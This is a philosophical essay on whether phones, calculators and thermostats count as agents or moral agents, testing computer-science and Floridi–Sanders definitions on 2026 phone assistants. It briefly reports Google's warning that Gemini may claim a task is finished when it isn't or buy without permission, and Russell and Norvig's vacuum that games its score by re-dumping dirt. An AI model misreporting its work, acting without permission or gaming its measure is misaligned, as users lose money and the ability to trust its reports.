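# Whether Cellphones and Other Ordinary Devices Are Artificial Moral Agents

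## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial moral agency is a topic in computer ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the moral problems computing raises. Philosophers who study it ask whether a manufactured thing can act, and whether it can act rightly or wrongly. Their usual examples are machines that seem to make decisions, such as care robots and self-driving cars. A cellphone is also a useful example, because some ordinary definitions of a moral agent seem to imply that a phone is one, though hardly anyone starts out believing that.

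Suppose a diner asks a phone for a 15% tip on $84, a sample question from *Siri AI in iOS 27*, MacRumors' guide to the current voice assistant on Apple's phones. The phone takes in the question, works out the answer and replies $12.60. This changes the world slightly, because the diner now knows the amount and the waiter may go home with more money. If an agent is a thing that acts, and the phone has just acted, then the phone is an agent. The phrase "moral agent" seems to be built like "tax lawyer". A tax lawyer is a lawyer who works on tax, so a moral agent should be an agent that acts in moral matters. How much to tip a waiter is a small moral matter, so on this reading the phone is a moral agent.

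Most people will feel that this argument has gone wrong, but it is hard to say where, partly because it conflates three questions: whether the phone is an agent, whether it is a moral agent, and whether being an agent matters morally at all.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, separates the first two questions. He asks whether robots and information systems are agents and then, supposing they are, whether anyone should hold them morally responsible. The third question is easier to overlook. A phone could be an agent in a sense that has no moral significance, just as weighing more than 100 grams has none. It could also matter a good deal without being an agent, because of how it affects people. Coeckelbergh's example is the speed bump, which has no mind but changes how people drive.

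### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Under the least demanding definition, an agent is anything whose actions change its surroundings, whatever goes on inside it. This is agency in the action-performing sense, and anything that has it is a minimal agent.

Many philosophers require more of an agent. Kenneth Einar Himma, whose analysis Coeckelbergh draws on, holds that agents are intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs perform acts, but a tree does not perform an act when it grows leaves. Coeckelbergh presents this as the standard account, on which an action is a doing that results from a mental state such as a desire or an intention. Philosophers call such states intentional, meaning that they are about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. The standard account is still not very demanding, because it does not require an agent to be free or rational.

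An artificial agent is an agent that somebody manufactured. Himma contrasts it with a natural agent, whose existence biology can explain. On his account, a sophisticated computer is plainly artificial, but it is an artificial agent only if it meets the criteria for being an agent. Everyone agrees that phones are manufactured, so the dispute is over whether they are agents.

The comparison with the tax lawyer does not hold for "moral agent." On the standard account, a moral agent is an agent that is subject to moral demands and that others can fittingly praise or blame for what it did. Himma ties this to two capacities, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. The word "moral" therefore describes what the agent can answer for, not the subject matter of its acts. When a dog bites a child, the act has some moral importance, but that does not make the dog a moral agent. The philosopher Luciano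 Floridi instead defines a moral agent as an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. A phone meets that definition much more easily, and a large part of the dispute arises because people have different definitions in mind.

A moral patient is something that people can wrong or benefit, so that its treatment matters for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but few would say that smashing a phone wrongs the phone, though it may wrong the owner.

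Five familiar cases show how these categories come apart.

| | Minimal agent | Has intentional states | Moral agent (standard account) | Moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No |
| Tree | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Dog | Yes | Yes, on most views | No | Yes |
| Small child | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |

A rock that rolls downhill and dents a car has changed its surroundings, but it is natural to say that the fall happened to the rock and the rock did nothing. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, takes this contrast between doing something and having something happen to one as the intuition that a theory of agency has to explain. The contrast can be hard to apply. When a tree's roots lift the pavement, the thin and thicker definitions differ on whether the tree did that or it merely happened. The exceptions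 in the last row include people with a psychotic condition that keeps them from understanding the moral character of what they do. Himma points out that we do not punish them.

A definition that includes trees will also include many other things. Misselhorn describes a well-known ranking of ethical agents by the philosopher James Moor. Its lowest grade, the "ethical impact agent", includes every technical device that has good or bad effects on human beings. A digital watch qualifies because it reminds its owner to keep appointments. A hammer arguably qualifies too, because it can drive in a nail or injure someone, and if a hammer is an agent, it is hard to think of a tool that isn't.

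A definition of "agent" can be broad without being faulty. The word "object" covers rocks, phones and people, and this causes little trouble because people conclude little from it. But calling someone an agent has usually allowed a speaker to go on and ask what their reasons were, or whether they were to blame, and those questions do not automatically apply when the word is used more widely. Coeckelbergh makes this complaint about the speed bump, which we do not want to call responsible for slowing us down. Misselhorn has a slightly different doubt about the watch. She thinks "agent" is probably the wrong word for it because the moral quality of its effects lies solely in how people use it.

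Defenders of the wide usage reply that the narrow one leaves some real harms undescribed. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a restatement of Floridi's position, argues for a concept of moral artificial agents that need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, and calls the approach "mind-less morality". This is coherent, but anyone who adopts the wide definition must either give up the conclusions that only the narrow one supported or argue for them anew. The argument about the tip does neither, because it uses the wide sense of "agent" to include the phone and then ends with a phrase that most people understand in the narrow sense.

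### What happens between the question and the answer

How much a phone does depends on which part of it one looks at. Three test cases cover most of the range.

The basic phone runs fixed programs. When someone types 84 × 0.15 into its calculator, the touchscreen registers where each finger lands and the program matches each position to a digit or symbol. When they press "=", the processor multiplies the numbers and sends the result to the display. The contact search compares the letters typed so far with each stored name and lists the matches. The alarm rings without anyone touching the phone, because its program repeatedly compares the clock with a stored time and starts the sound when the two match. In all of these programs, the same input in the same state always gives the same output unless someone replaces the software.

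The learning phone has a keyboard or a call filter that changes with use. A simple version of such a keyboard counts which words its owner types after which others. If the owner has typed "tomorrow" twelve times after "see you" and "tonight" nine times, the keyboard suggests "tomorrow" first. After the owner types "see you tonight" four more times, it suggests "tonight" first. Real keyboards tend to use small neural networks instead of counts, but the principle is the same. A call filter can work similarly, scoring each incoming call and adjusting how it scores them whenever the owner marks one as spam. The engineers wrote the rule for updating the numbers but did not choose the numbers themselves, so two initially identical phones can treat the same call differently after a year with different owners.

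The phone with an assistant has a built-in AI model that answers open questions and carries out tasks in other apps. If the diner asks this phone the question about the tip aloud, software turns the sound into text and passes it to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing. The model produces a reply piece by piece. No programmer wrote a rule for that sentence. According to Apple (2026), the models behind its new assistant, Siri AI, run partly on the device and partly on the company's servers. Apple also says that a component called the system orchestrator connects the assistant to an index of the user's own content and to tools for acting in apps.

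Carrying out a task takes more steps. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page for the company's assistant, describes how Gemini handles a request such as "Book a ride to the airport". If Gemini has a direct software link to a suitable app, it uses that. Otherwise, it may ask for missing details, and it draws up a plan, which the user may have to confirm. It then opens the app in a virtual phone environment on the real phone and works through the app's ordinary screens in the background. In systems of this kind, the model typically receives the request and the current screen, outputs the next tap or scroll, receives the resulting screen, and repeats the process. Gemini returns control to the user for the last step, such as placing the order. Google also warns that the assistant may put the wrong quantity in the cart, report a task as finished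 when it isn't, or complete a purchase without permission.

Gemini can operate an app without the user or the app's developer specifying each tap. According to Google's Android Developers Blog (2026), it can order a latte or fill a shopping cart from a grocery list without developers writing code for it. In *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Google's May announcement of the features, Brooks (2026) gives the example of finding a class syllabus in the user's email and then putting the required books in a cart.

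Announcements are advertising, so a hands-on test is better evidence. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had the assistant look up rides to the airport in the Uber app and check whether prices were unusually high. It listed the options and their costs and reported that no surge pricing applied. It also filled a grocery order and repeated a coffee order from some weeks earlier, though these took some back-and-forth, and it left the payment to him.

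These abilities are no longer limited to a demonstration model. 9to5Google reported that the Pixel 11, Google's August 2026 phone, supported them in over 40 apps. In November, Google extended the wider package of features to the previous year's Pixel 10 and a Motorola phone (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). Apple's assistant can draft an email or edit and share a set of photos, and Apple made it available in more languages in October. Apple has also described a password feature that goes through websites to sign in and replace weak passwords for the user (quoted in Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates*).

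Most of this begins with a request. For errands, Brooks stresses that Gemini "only acts on your command". But the phone also offers some information unasked. Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 phones offer more proactive AI notifications and help* (2026) describes cards that appear with flight details, for instance, when a friend messages about a coming trip.

A single phone bought in 2026 may well have the alarm, the keyboard and the assistant. Siri AI itself fits two of the three categories, because its drafts imitate the way the user normally writes to each recipient. Technology companies now call software of the third kind an "AI agent", meaning roughly a program that carries out tasks for somebody, as an estate agent does. This label does not settle whether the program is an agent in either of the philosophical senses, just as the word "plan" in a help page does not show that the phone has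 intentions.

### Where the debate came from

Philosophers wondered about non-human moral agents long before there were computers. Miller and Larson (2005), in *Angels and artifacts*, mention Aristotle on the Greek gods and Aquinas on angels. The worry about angels was that they might not be independent enough of God to make their own moral choices. The same worry applies to phones, which might not be independent enough of the companies that write their software.

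The modern debate took shape in computer ethics between about 2000 and 2009. Miller and Larson cite a 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser among the early contributions, and they note a lively parallel discussion of speed bumps that began with the sociologist Bruno Latour. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) started from the traditional division between moral evil, which people cause through war or torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. They argued that autonomous programs on the internet were producing cases that mixed the two.

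Floridi and Sanders's best-known paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), went further and proposed that a thing is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, in technical senses that do not require a mind. Much of the later work responded to this paper. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* countered that a program whose controlling table of rules cannot change is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Himma defended the traditional requirements. Coeckelbergh accused Floridi and Sanders of lowering the threshold for moral agency and suggested looking instead at how machines appear to the people who deal with them.

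These writers all worked before phones like today's existed. In 2004 an ordinary mobile phone was close to the basic phone, perhaps with a keypad that could store a new word. "Ordinary device" then meant a thermostat, a watch or a calculator, and a machine that could take a spoken request and operate another company's software was a speculative example. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, and Apple first built Siri into it in 2011. An argument from those earlier years about simple devices may therefore apply to a phone's alarm but not to its assistant.

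## Definitions of an agent as anything that senses and responds

Computer scientists, as well as philosophers, call simple devices agents. Computer scientists were doing so routinely by the 1990s, and some of their definitions are still in use. These definitions differ mainly in how many conditions they add to the idea of acting, so a calculator, a thermostat or the basic phone can meet one definition but not another.

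### Anything that acts

*Agents and Environments*, a section of a textbook by the computer scientists Poole and Mackworth, gives the widest definition of an agent, "something that acts in an environment", and its examples include a person, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. This definition is almost the same as that of a minimal agent. The textbook counts displaying information as an action, so the calculator qualifies when it shows a number. The thermostat qualifies when it turns on the heating, and the phone when it rings.

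Many other things qualify as agents too. In the textbook's first edition, *Agents* also listed the wind and gravity as examples. Poole and Mackworth (2023) ask students in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1* whether even a book can do things, such as convince or inspire people.

Calling the wind an agent makes more sense from a designer's point of view. Someone who builds a delivery robot has to allow for everything that might change the robot's surroundings, and a gust of wind can knock over a parcel as easily as a person can. Poole and Mackworth separate purposive agents, which have preferences and act on them, from everything else, which they call "nature". The thermostat counts as purposive. According to *Agents Situated in Environments*, another section of the textbook, it contains a preference for a pleasant room temperature, though it arguably does not know this. The preferences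 in such a device are often just those of its designer.

### Sensors, actuators and the calculator

The best-known definition in AI adds sensing. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands. A program senses by receiving keystrokes, files and network data, and it acts by displaying things, writing files or sending data. A book is not an agent under this definition because it senses nothing.

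Russell and Norvig call what an agent senses at one moment a percept, and everything it has sensed so far its percept sequence. What the agent does may depend on the whole sequence, but not on anything it hasn't sensed. This lets them describe any agent's behaviour with a single mathematical function, the agent function, which assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. If P is the set of percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A the set of actions, the agent function is

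f: P* → A

They use a hand-held calculator to show how far this idea stretches. Suppose that each key press is a percept and each change or non-change of the display is an action. For the sum 2 + 2, the function includes these rows:

| Keys pressed so far | Number on the display |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 2 + | 2 |
| 2 + 2 | 2 |
| 2 + 2 = | 4 |

Russell and Norvig give only the last row, but the calculator has to do something after every key. Pressing "=" gives 4 after 2 + 2 and 12.6 after 84 × 0.15, so the calculator must keep some trace of the earlier keys. A thermostat can follow two rules, "too cold, heating on" and "warm enough, heating off", and look only at the current temperature. Russell and Norvig call an agent that ignores everything but its current percept a simple reflex agent. By this measure the calculator is more sophisticated than the thermostat, although the thermostat works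 without anyone in the room.

Nobody could write out the calculator's whole function as a table. On a calculator with 16 keys (ten digits, a decimal point, four operations and "="), working out the tip on $84 takes eight key presses. A table of every sequence up to that length would have 16 + 16² + … + 16⁸ rows, or about 4.6 billion. The calculator contains a short program instead. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, which describes from outside what an agent does, from the agent program, which runs inside it. Two calculators with quite different circuits have the same agent function if they always show the same numbers for the same key presses.

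The definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so the basic phone easily meets it. Its touchscreen, microphone and clock are sensors, and its screen, speaker and radio are actuators.

Russell and Norvig accept that a calculator is also an agent under this definition, but they add that analysing it as one "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". Anyone who knows that the device does arithmetic can already predict that it will display 4 for 2 + 2, without describing its percepts and actions. They describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and say it was never supposed to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In a sense, they say, all engineers design things that interact with the world, and AI deals with those that have a lot of computing power and whose tasks require nontrivial decisions.

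International standards bodies have adopted a similar definition. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI agent as something automated that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. "Automated" means working without human intervention under specified conditions. A thermostat meets this definition if a goal can be one its designer built in. A calculator is a doubtful case, because it does the sum unaided but needs a person to press every key. oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, a technical report on today's AI agents from a standards group for connected devices, repeats the definition word for word. The definition therefore covers systems that break complex problems into steps and, read literally, thermostats as well.

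### Agents and mere programs

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to draw a firmer line between agents and other programs. They objected that Russell and Norvig's definition made every program an agent. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, then taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

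Franklin and Graesser reviewed about ten rival definitions of an agent, which gave little help because they conflicted. One required action in the real world, which excluded software. Another required agents to hold dialogues and negotiate, which excluded nearly all ordinary programs. They instead started from clear examples, such as people, most animals, some mobile robots and certain programs that run on networks, and asked what these have in common. They concluded that an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in a way that affects what it will sense later.

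Under the first clause, whether something is an agent depends on its setting. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which is no longer an agent in a completely dark room because it can't sense anything there. A phone in flight mode is cut off from the mobile network, but it can still respond to its clock and its owner's touch.

The definition excludes programs mainly by requiring that an agent act over time and that its actions affect what it senses later. Franklin and Graesser test both requirements on a payroll program, which takes in hours and pay rates and puts out payslips. The program fails the first because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again", and the second because the payslips do not normally change what it takes in next time.

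Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" covers machines, because they count goals that a designer has put into a system as well as drives that evolution has put into animals. The agenda has to be in the system, but it does not matter who chose it. A thermostat therefore meets every clause of their definition. It is in the room, it measures the temperature and switches the heating for as long as it has power, and the resulting warmth changes its next reading. Franklin and Graesser admit that this result is strange but accept it as a risk of having any definition.

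Like the payroll program, the calculator is not an agent under this definition, because it answers one query and stops, and showing 4 does not change anything it senses. Its answer can affect the next input through the user, as when the diner sees 12.60 and then adds it to 84. But a clerk who notices a mistake on a payslip will also type in different figures next month. If effects that pass through a person's decision counted, the payroll program would also meet the requirement that output affect later input, and Franklin and Graesser would lose one of their two reasons for excluding it. They seem to have a more direct effect in mind, though their argument depends heavily on the word "normally".

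They also point out that a program's task does not determine whether it is an agent. A spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that monitors a person's typing and corrects errors as they occur "might well be". The phone's contact search is closer to the second kind than the calculator is, because it revises its list after every letter, though it still stops when the user closes it.

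Whether the basic phone qualifies depends on what it does between queries, since a phone that is merely switched on is no more an agent than a person in a coma. The alarm may qualify, because it checks the clock day and night and its designers gave it the goal of making a noise at the right time. However, the noise doesn't affect the clock. It usually leads someone to press "stop", which the phone then senses, but that again depends on a person. Temperature control is a clearer case. When a phone gets too hot, it slows down its processor, which cools the phone and lowers the next reading. A thermostat works the same way, so if a wall thermostat is an agent, the phone seems to be one too.

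Franklin and Graesser allow agents to contain other agents. They describe a program called Sumpy that looked after the files on a computer. One part of it moved through the file system, two others compressed files and made backups, and a fourth put Sumpy to sleep when the machine was busy. They count Sumpy and each of these parts as agents. But a subroutine of an agent need not be an agent. This has the slightly odd result that the diner's phone, which displays $12.60, is plausibly an agent, but the program in it that worked out the tip is not.

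### The weak and strong notions

A year earlier, the British computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) had proposed a more demanding list in *Intelligent agents*. They say that in the most general usage, which they call the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness.

Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time. The environment can be a user at a screen, so the phone and the calculator are both reactive.

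Autonomy means operating without direct human intervention and having some control over one's own actions and internal state. The calculator lacks it. The alarm meets the first condition, since it rings with nobody touching it, but whether it has any control over its actions and state is harder to judge. In *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter, Wooldridge explains this kind of control by contrasting agents with what programmers call objects, which are bundles of data and procedures. Once an object makes a procedure available, other parts of the software can run it at any time, and the object has no control over whether they do. Most of the basic phone works this way. The calculator, for example, opens whenever someone taps its icon.

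Other writers define autonomy differently. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it has sensed itself. By that definition, the alarm has no autonomy and the learning phone's keyboard has a little. Under the ISO/IEC standard, no keyboard is autonomous, because an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention, control or oversight.

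Pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Wooldridge warns that goal-directed behaviour, which the alarm seems to show, is easy to program, because programmers write every procedure to achieve some goal. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can run, simply takes an input and returns an output, as does a calculator. Wooldridge considers it hard to build a system that keeps checking whether its goal still makes sense. The alarm doesn't do this, so if it is set for seven, it rings at seven even if its owner got up at six.

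Social ability is the property the basic phone most clearly lacks, at least on a strict reading. The phone exchanges signals with the network, but Wooldridge says that exchanging streams of bits is not real social ability, by which he means negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own goals. A lenient reader could require less, since Wooldridge and Jennings ask only for interaction through "some kind of agent-communication language". Franklin and Graesser noticed this looseness and asked how the definition would apply to a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive language.

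Wooldridge calls the thermostat an agent but not an intelligent agent. For him, an agent is a computer system that is in some environment and acts in it autonomously to meet its design objectives. His other example is xbiff, a program that watched a user's inbox and changed an icon when there was unread mail. The basic phone has a similar icon, so it is an agent in this sense too. An intelligent agent must also have reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability.

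A phone with an assistant comes much closer to being an agent. One of the imagined future scenes that open Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 paper features a digital assistant that learns a conference has accepted its owner's paper and, without prompting, starts looking into travel. They were careful not to claim that such systems were imminent. Phones in 2026 do parts of this, such as showing flight details unasked, but they still wait for a command before running errands.

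The strong notion keeps all four properties and also requires researchers to either think about the system or build it using concepts normally applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The first option is very easy to satisfy. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who noted that one can coherently treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes we want it to. They agree with him that this gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler explanation of how a switch works. They think it makes sense to describe a system in terms of beliefs when that is the simplest description.

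Requiring a system to have beliefs sounds tougher. Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, reads the strong notion this way and takes it to require that the program explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions, which the basic phone does not do. But programmers can mean very little by "belief". In *Agents and Environments*, an agent's belief state is all the information it has remembered, and for a program that follows a fixed list of instructions this can be just a counter marking its place in the list. The calculator's trace of "84 ×" would be a belief state in that sense. It does not follow that the calculator has an intentional state, which the standard account requires.

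### What the definitions were for

None of these authors drew a moral conclusion from a definition of an agent. They wanted to build software and discuss it with each other. Wooldridge and Jennings remark that agreement on "potentially trivial terminological details" hardly matters if people are developing useful applications, though they worry that "agent" could become a noise word. Franklin and Graesser hoped to give researchers a common set of names. Lind would let the software designer decide what counts as an agent, partly because he had found designers' disagreements about this annoying. The ISO/IEC standard includes a warning that words such as "knowledge" and "decisions" are not meant to anthropomorphise AI systems.

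Some of the vocabulary can easily mislead a philosopher because it sounds moral but has a technical meaning. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that "does the right thing", meaning the action with the best expected score on a performance measure, which the designer usually picks. If a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on how much dirt it cleans up, the right thing may be to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Russell and Norvig treat this as a badly chosen measure, not as misconduct by the vacuum cleaner. Wooldridge and Jennings also list "benevolence" as an attribute of agents, defined as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what they are asked. A calculator can be benevolent in this sense without being kind.

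Showing that a phone meets one of these definitions establishes something about how it behaves or how engineers might usefully model it. Concluding that the phone deserves praise or blame would require a further premise from outside computer science. The table gives the verdicts on a strict reading, counting a designer's goals as the device's own.

| Definition | Calculator | Thermostat | Basic phone |
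|---|---|---|---|
| Poole and Mackworth: acts in an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig: senses and acts | Yes, but pointless to say so | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC: automated, senses, responds, has goals | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, through its alarm |
| Wooldridge: acts autonomously to meet design objectives | No | Yes | Yes, through its mail icon |
| Franklin and Graesser: acts over time and affects its later sensing | No | Yes | Yes, through its temperature control |
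| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No | No, mainly for lack of social ability |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | No | No | No |

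## Floridi and Sanders's three conditions, tested on a phone

Floridi and Sanders wanted a definition of "agent" they could use in ethics, but they did not try to revise the computer scientists' definitions. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) cites Franklin and Graesser's paper as evidence that people disagree about what counts as an agent even in principle. He thinks any definition depends on which features of a thing people choose to consider, and that they should settle this before arguing over whether the thing is an agent.

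Floridi and Sanders model their approach to agency on Alan Turing's 1950 approach to intelligence. Turing avoided the problem of defining intelligence by choosing a setting, a conversation held through a computer interface, and saying what a machine would have to do there to count as intelligent. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders state exactly what an observer records about a system, then ask whether the recorded behaviour meets three conditions.

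### Observables, states and transitions

Floridi explains the method through an overheard conversation about an object that nobody names. Anne says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben says the engine isn't original and the leather is worn. Carole says the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. The speakers notice what an owner, a mechanic and an insurer would notice.

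Each observer has chosen a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that the observer records. Floridi calls each recorded feature an observable, which is a variable with a fixed range of values and a statement of what it stands for. For a phone, one observable might be "sound", with the values "silent" and "ringing", and another might be "last key pressed". Any finite, non-empty set of observables is a level of abstraction. If one observer records everything that another does and something more, her level is lower, or more concrete.

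In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders distinguish levels of abstraction from levels of organisation. A phone's chips are parts of the phone whether or not anyone records what they do, while a level of abstraction is part of how someone describes the phone. A "lower" level of abstraction therefore doesn't mean one nearer the circuits.

The values of all the observables at one moment make up the system's state at that level. When a value changes, the system moves to a new state, and this move is a transition. Formally, a transition system is a non-empty set S of states with a family of transitions, each of which is a relation on S:

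T ⊆ S × S

The pair (s, s′) belongs to T if the transition can take the system from state s to state s′. If T also contains (s, s″), the transition is non-deterministic, because s does not determine the next state.

Suppose an observer records only taps on the screen and whether the phone's torch is on. At that level the phone has two states, torch off and torch on, and a tap on the torch icon switches it between them. The tap is an input, so the transition is external. A transition that takes no input and produces no output is internal.

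Which transitions are internal depends on what the observer records. If an observer records a car's speed but not the time, the position of the accelerator or the petrol it uses, its acceleration to 60 miles per hour looks like an internal transition, because the car seems to speed up by itself. An observer who also recorded the accelerator's position would see the car responding to the driver's foot.

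### Why an earthquake is not enough

Everyone accepts that people are moral agents, so Floridi starts with a person, Alice, and asks what makes her an agent of any kind. At the least detailed level of description he considers, she is an agent if she is a system within an environment and initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power over time. This definition is close to Poole and Mackworth's, under which the wind is an agent, and it makes earthquakes agents for the same reason.

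Floridi accepts that Alice and an earthquake do not differ at this level. But he says earthquakes "can hardly count as agents", and concludes that the description leaves out too much. He gives no further argument that earthquakes are not agents, so a reader willing to call the wind an agent could reject his conclusion. He responds by adding more detail to the description of the system and requiring it to have three properties to count as an agent.

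Interactivity means that the agent and its environment can act on each other. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* describes it as responding to a stimulus by changing state.

Autonomy means that the agent can change state without directly responding to an interaction, so it must have at least two states and an internal transition between them. People now mean much more by the word. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, follows the OECD in using "autonomy" for the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. By that measure, Google's assistant gives up some autonomy when it hands the last step of an order back to the user. It loses none in Floridi and Sanders's sense, which has no degrees and depends only on whether a system has internal transitions.

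Adaptability means that the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Floridi's examples include programs that learn to detect fraudulent card payments and vehicles that learn to drive on public roads. He wants this condition to capture systems that seem to learn from experience how to operate.

His examples do not always clearly separate autonomy from adaptability. He illustrates autonomy with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which he says learned from so many games that its programmers could not explain its play in chess terms. But learning from games means changing rules, so the example seems to belong under adaptability.

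To show what each condition contributes, Floridi imagines watching various things through an ordinary video camera for 30 seconds. A rock has none of the three properties. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox and a mill are only interactive. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. The solar system, an example of a closed system, is autonomous and adaptable but not interactive. The juggernaut, a huge vehicle that carries a statue of the god Vishnu in an annual procession, is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Alice has all three properties and is therefore the only agent among them. Floridi gives no example of something that is adaptable but neither interactive nor autonomous, because he finds such a thing difficult to conceive of.

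The camera is meant to stop observers from using what they already know. A rock interacts with its surroundings through erosion, for instance, but nobody could see that in 30 seconds. Yet several of the verdicts are hard to reach from the film. A camera doesn't record temperature, and 30 seconds is very little time to see the rules change for a thermostat, or even for Alice. Also, if adaptability means that *interactions* change the rules, then nothing can be adaptable without being interactive, and Floridi's entry for the solar system contradicts his own definition.

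Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, calls the examples "particularly problematic" and draws up a new table of how the three properties relate. The mistakes in the original table make it a poor guide to applying the conditions, though they do not refute the conditions themselves. It is safer to return to the definitions and state exactly what the observer records for each device.

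### A thermostat, an email filter and a box of beads

Floridi does this himself with a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' condition as well as the room temperature. If an observer records these inputs, the device's state and how it controls the heater, the thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. The camera table classed a thermostat as adaptable, which is less plausible because an ordinary thermostat follows the same rule all winter.

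The result depends on which observables the observer records. If the observer records only the device's colour, the device is not interactive. If the colour changes in response to something in the room that the observer doesn't record, the device counts as autonomous, because its state changes with no recorded cause. When the observer adds that cause to the observables, the device becomes interactive and is no longer autonomous. Floridi thinks a future thermostat would be an agent if it were autonomous and could regulate its own operating criteria, perhaps through software.

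Floridi's email filter is already an agent on this account. It sorts incoming messages and learns what to block from the user, who can review its work at any time. An observer who records which messages arrive and which get through, but not the algorithm, sees the filter's way of sorting change. He uses a much simpler learning machine to explain what would happen if the observer could see the algorithm too.

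The machine is Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and coloured beads to play noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. It has one matchbox for each of the 304 positions in which it can be Menace's turn, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. The beads in each box stand for the legal moves from that position, with a different colour for each square. To make Menace's move, a person finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and plays the move it stands for.

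If Menace lost the game, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box it used. If it tied, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more. Suppose a box holds two white beads and two red ones, so Menace plays red half the time. If it plays red and loses, two white beads and one red remain, and the chance of red falls to a third. If it then plays white and wins, the box holds five white beads and one red, and the chance of red falls to one in six. Floridi says that after enough games, the random draw can no longer produce a losing move.

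Michie (1963) described this in terms from experimental psychology, as trial-and-error learning with reinforcement. He also noted that such a device works only if the points of choice are few enough to list one by one. Noughts and crosses has few enough, but chess would need far more matchboxes than anyone could make.

Floridi considers Menace at three levels of abstraction. An observer watching a single game sees the opponent's moves go in and Menace's moves come out. At this level Menace is interactive, and Floridi also counts it as autonomous, but the observer can't tell from one game whether its way of playing changes. An observer watching a whole series of games sees it lose less and less often. Statistics would confirm that the rule behind its moves is changing, so Menace is also adaptable and counts as an agent.

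Another observer records the same series of games but also looks inside the boxes and reads the operator's instructions. To this observer, Menace has always followed the same rule of drawing a bead at random from the right box. Only the contents of the boxes, which are part of its state, have changed. Menace is therefore not adaptable at this level, so it is not an agent.

It is less obvious why Menace counts as autonomous. Except at the start of a game, it moves only in response to its opponent. Floridi seems to count it as autonomous because its changes of state look non-deterministic, in that the same position can lead to different moves. This suggests a looser reading of autonomy, on which a system is autonomous if the input does not settle what it does. The strict reading requires the system to act without any input. A phone's alarm can be used to test the strict reading and its keyboard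 to test the looser one.

### The basic phone and its alarm

The basic phone is interactive. Its display changes when someone taps the screen, and it acts on its surroundings by lighting up or making a noise.

The phone's calculator is not autonomous on either reading, because it does nothing until someone presses a key, and the same keys always produce the same number. Considered alone, the calculator is in the same category as the postbox and the mill.

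Suppose an observer records touches on a phone's screen and sound from its speaker, but not the time. At seven in the morning, the alarm rings while the phone lies untouched. The phone has gone from silent to ringing without any stimulus that the observer recorded, so it is autonomous at this level of abstraction. It meets the shorter wording of the condition in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which requires only the ability to change state without a stimulus. This holds even if one objects that the ring is an output and that a transition with an output is external.

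Whether recording the clock removes the phone's autonomy, as recording the cause of the colour change did for the thermostat, depends on whether the clock is part of the system. If the system is only the alarm program, the clock is an outside input. The program responds to the reading "07:00" as a thermostat responds to a cold room, so it is not autonomous. But if the system is the whole phone, the clock's advance from 06:59 to 07:00 is an internal transition, because it happens without anyone doing anything to the phone. Phones use outside signals to correct their clocks, but they keep counting between corrections.

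So the basic phone is autonomous even when the observer can see the clock, but only in the way a pendulum is. This doesn't suggest that the phone decides when to ring. Its owner set the alarm the night before, and an observer who had also recorded that would have known when it would ring.

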